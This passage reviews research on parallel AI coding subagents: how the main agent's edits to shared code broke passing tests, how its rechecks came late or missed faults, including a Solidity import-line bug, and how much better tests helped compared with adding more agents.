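The subagents study also traced tests that had once passed and later failed. In 7 of the 70 runs in which subagents wrote code, the main agent made 12 edits to subagents' modules that were each followed by at least five new test failures. In total, 197 passing tests failed after these edits, and 108 of them never passed again. These figures can't show what share of runs or edits led to breakage, because the paper gives no rule for choosing the 12 edits and doesn't say how many similar edits did no harm. The researchers seem to have selected them because tests failed afterwards.

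*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* identified 30 intervals with lasting test losses across 12 long runs, where an interval is the time between two saved versions of the program. The main agent was the only one writing code in 24 of these intervals, which contained 386 of the 454 lost tests.

The paper says that most losses occurred after the main agent had rechecked the program. Its figures support a slightly different conclusion, that agents usually did check, but often late, and that the checks often missed the fault. In 29 of the 30 intervals, some agent compared the new program with the original after the damage. But in 17 of the 29 loss intervals in a related count, no agent had done so between the main agent's last edit to shared code and the next saved version. In 11 intervals, which contained 54% of the lost tests, an agent reran a large stored set of inputs and found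 no difference while hidden tests were failing.

The stored inputs did not exercise the code that had changed. In a compiler for the Solidity programming language, the main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every Solidity import line. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on single-line programs, and they passed. Four new sessions later took over the code and wrote their own programs with several lines and files. Each ran into the fault within 4 to 38 minutes.

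Semantic conflicts between parallel changes caused only a minority of these losses. The study attributed 15 breaks in the long multi-agent runs to edits of code that every input passes through, and only six of those breaks involved editing or calling a subagent's code. Those six accounted for 20 of the 359 tests that the runs lost permanently. Single agents also caused 15 breaks of the same general kind. The evidence is therefore mainly about how agents recheck a program after changing shared code, which an integrator has to do whether or not the changes were made in parallel.

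In one small comparison, giving agents better tests helped more than adding agents. For the sqlparse library, the researchers gave the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored the programs on the other 368. Without the 93 tests, a single agent passed 71.5% and a team passed 82.0%. With them, the single agent passed 86.7%, and two teams passed 86.1% and 87.0%.

### Reviewing the combined change

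Barros Filho and Borba argue, without giving measurements, that code review finds some semantic conflicts but is slow and error-prone, and that a team relying on it alone may miss many. None of the trials described here showed human reviewers the combined program, so they don't measure how many conflicts reviewers would notice or how often reviewers would object to a sound merge.

There is also little evidence on language models as reviewers. Barbosa and colleagues asked a model to write tests, not to judge the merge. In the earlier experiment with a merger agent, a report on where two halves of a class disagreed did not raise the average score.

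A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same merges, some with known conflicts. One group would see each diff separately, as on most code-hosting sites, and the other would see both diffs together. For the price service, the second group would see A's cache and B's bulk update side by side. The test would have to measure conflicts found, false alarms, and review time.
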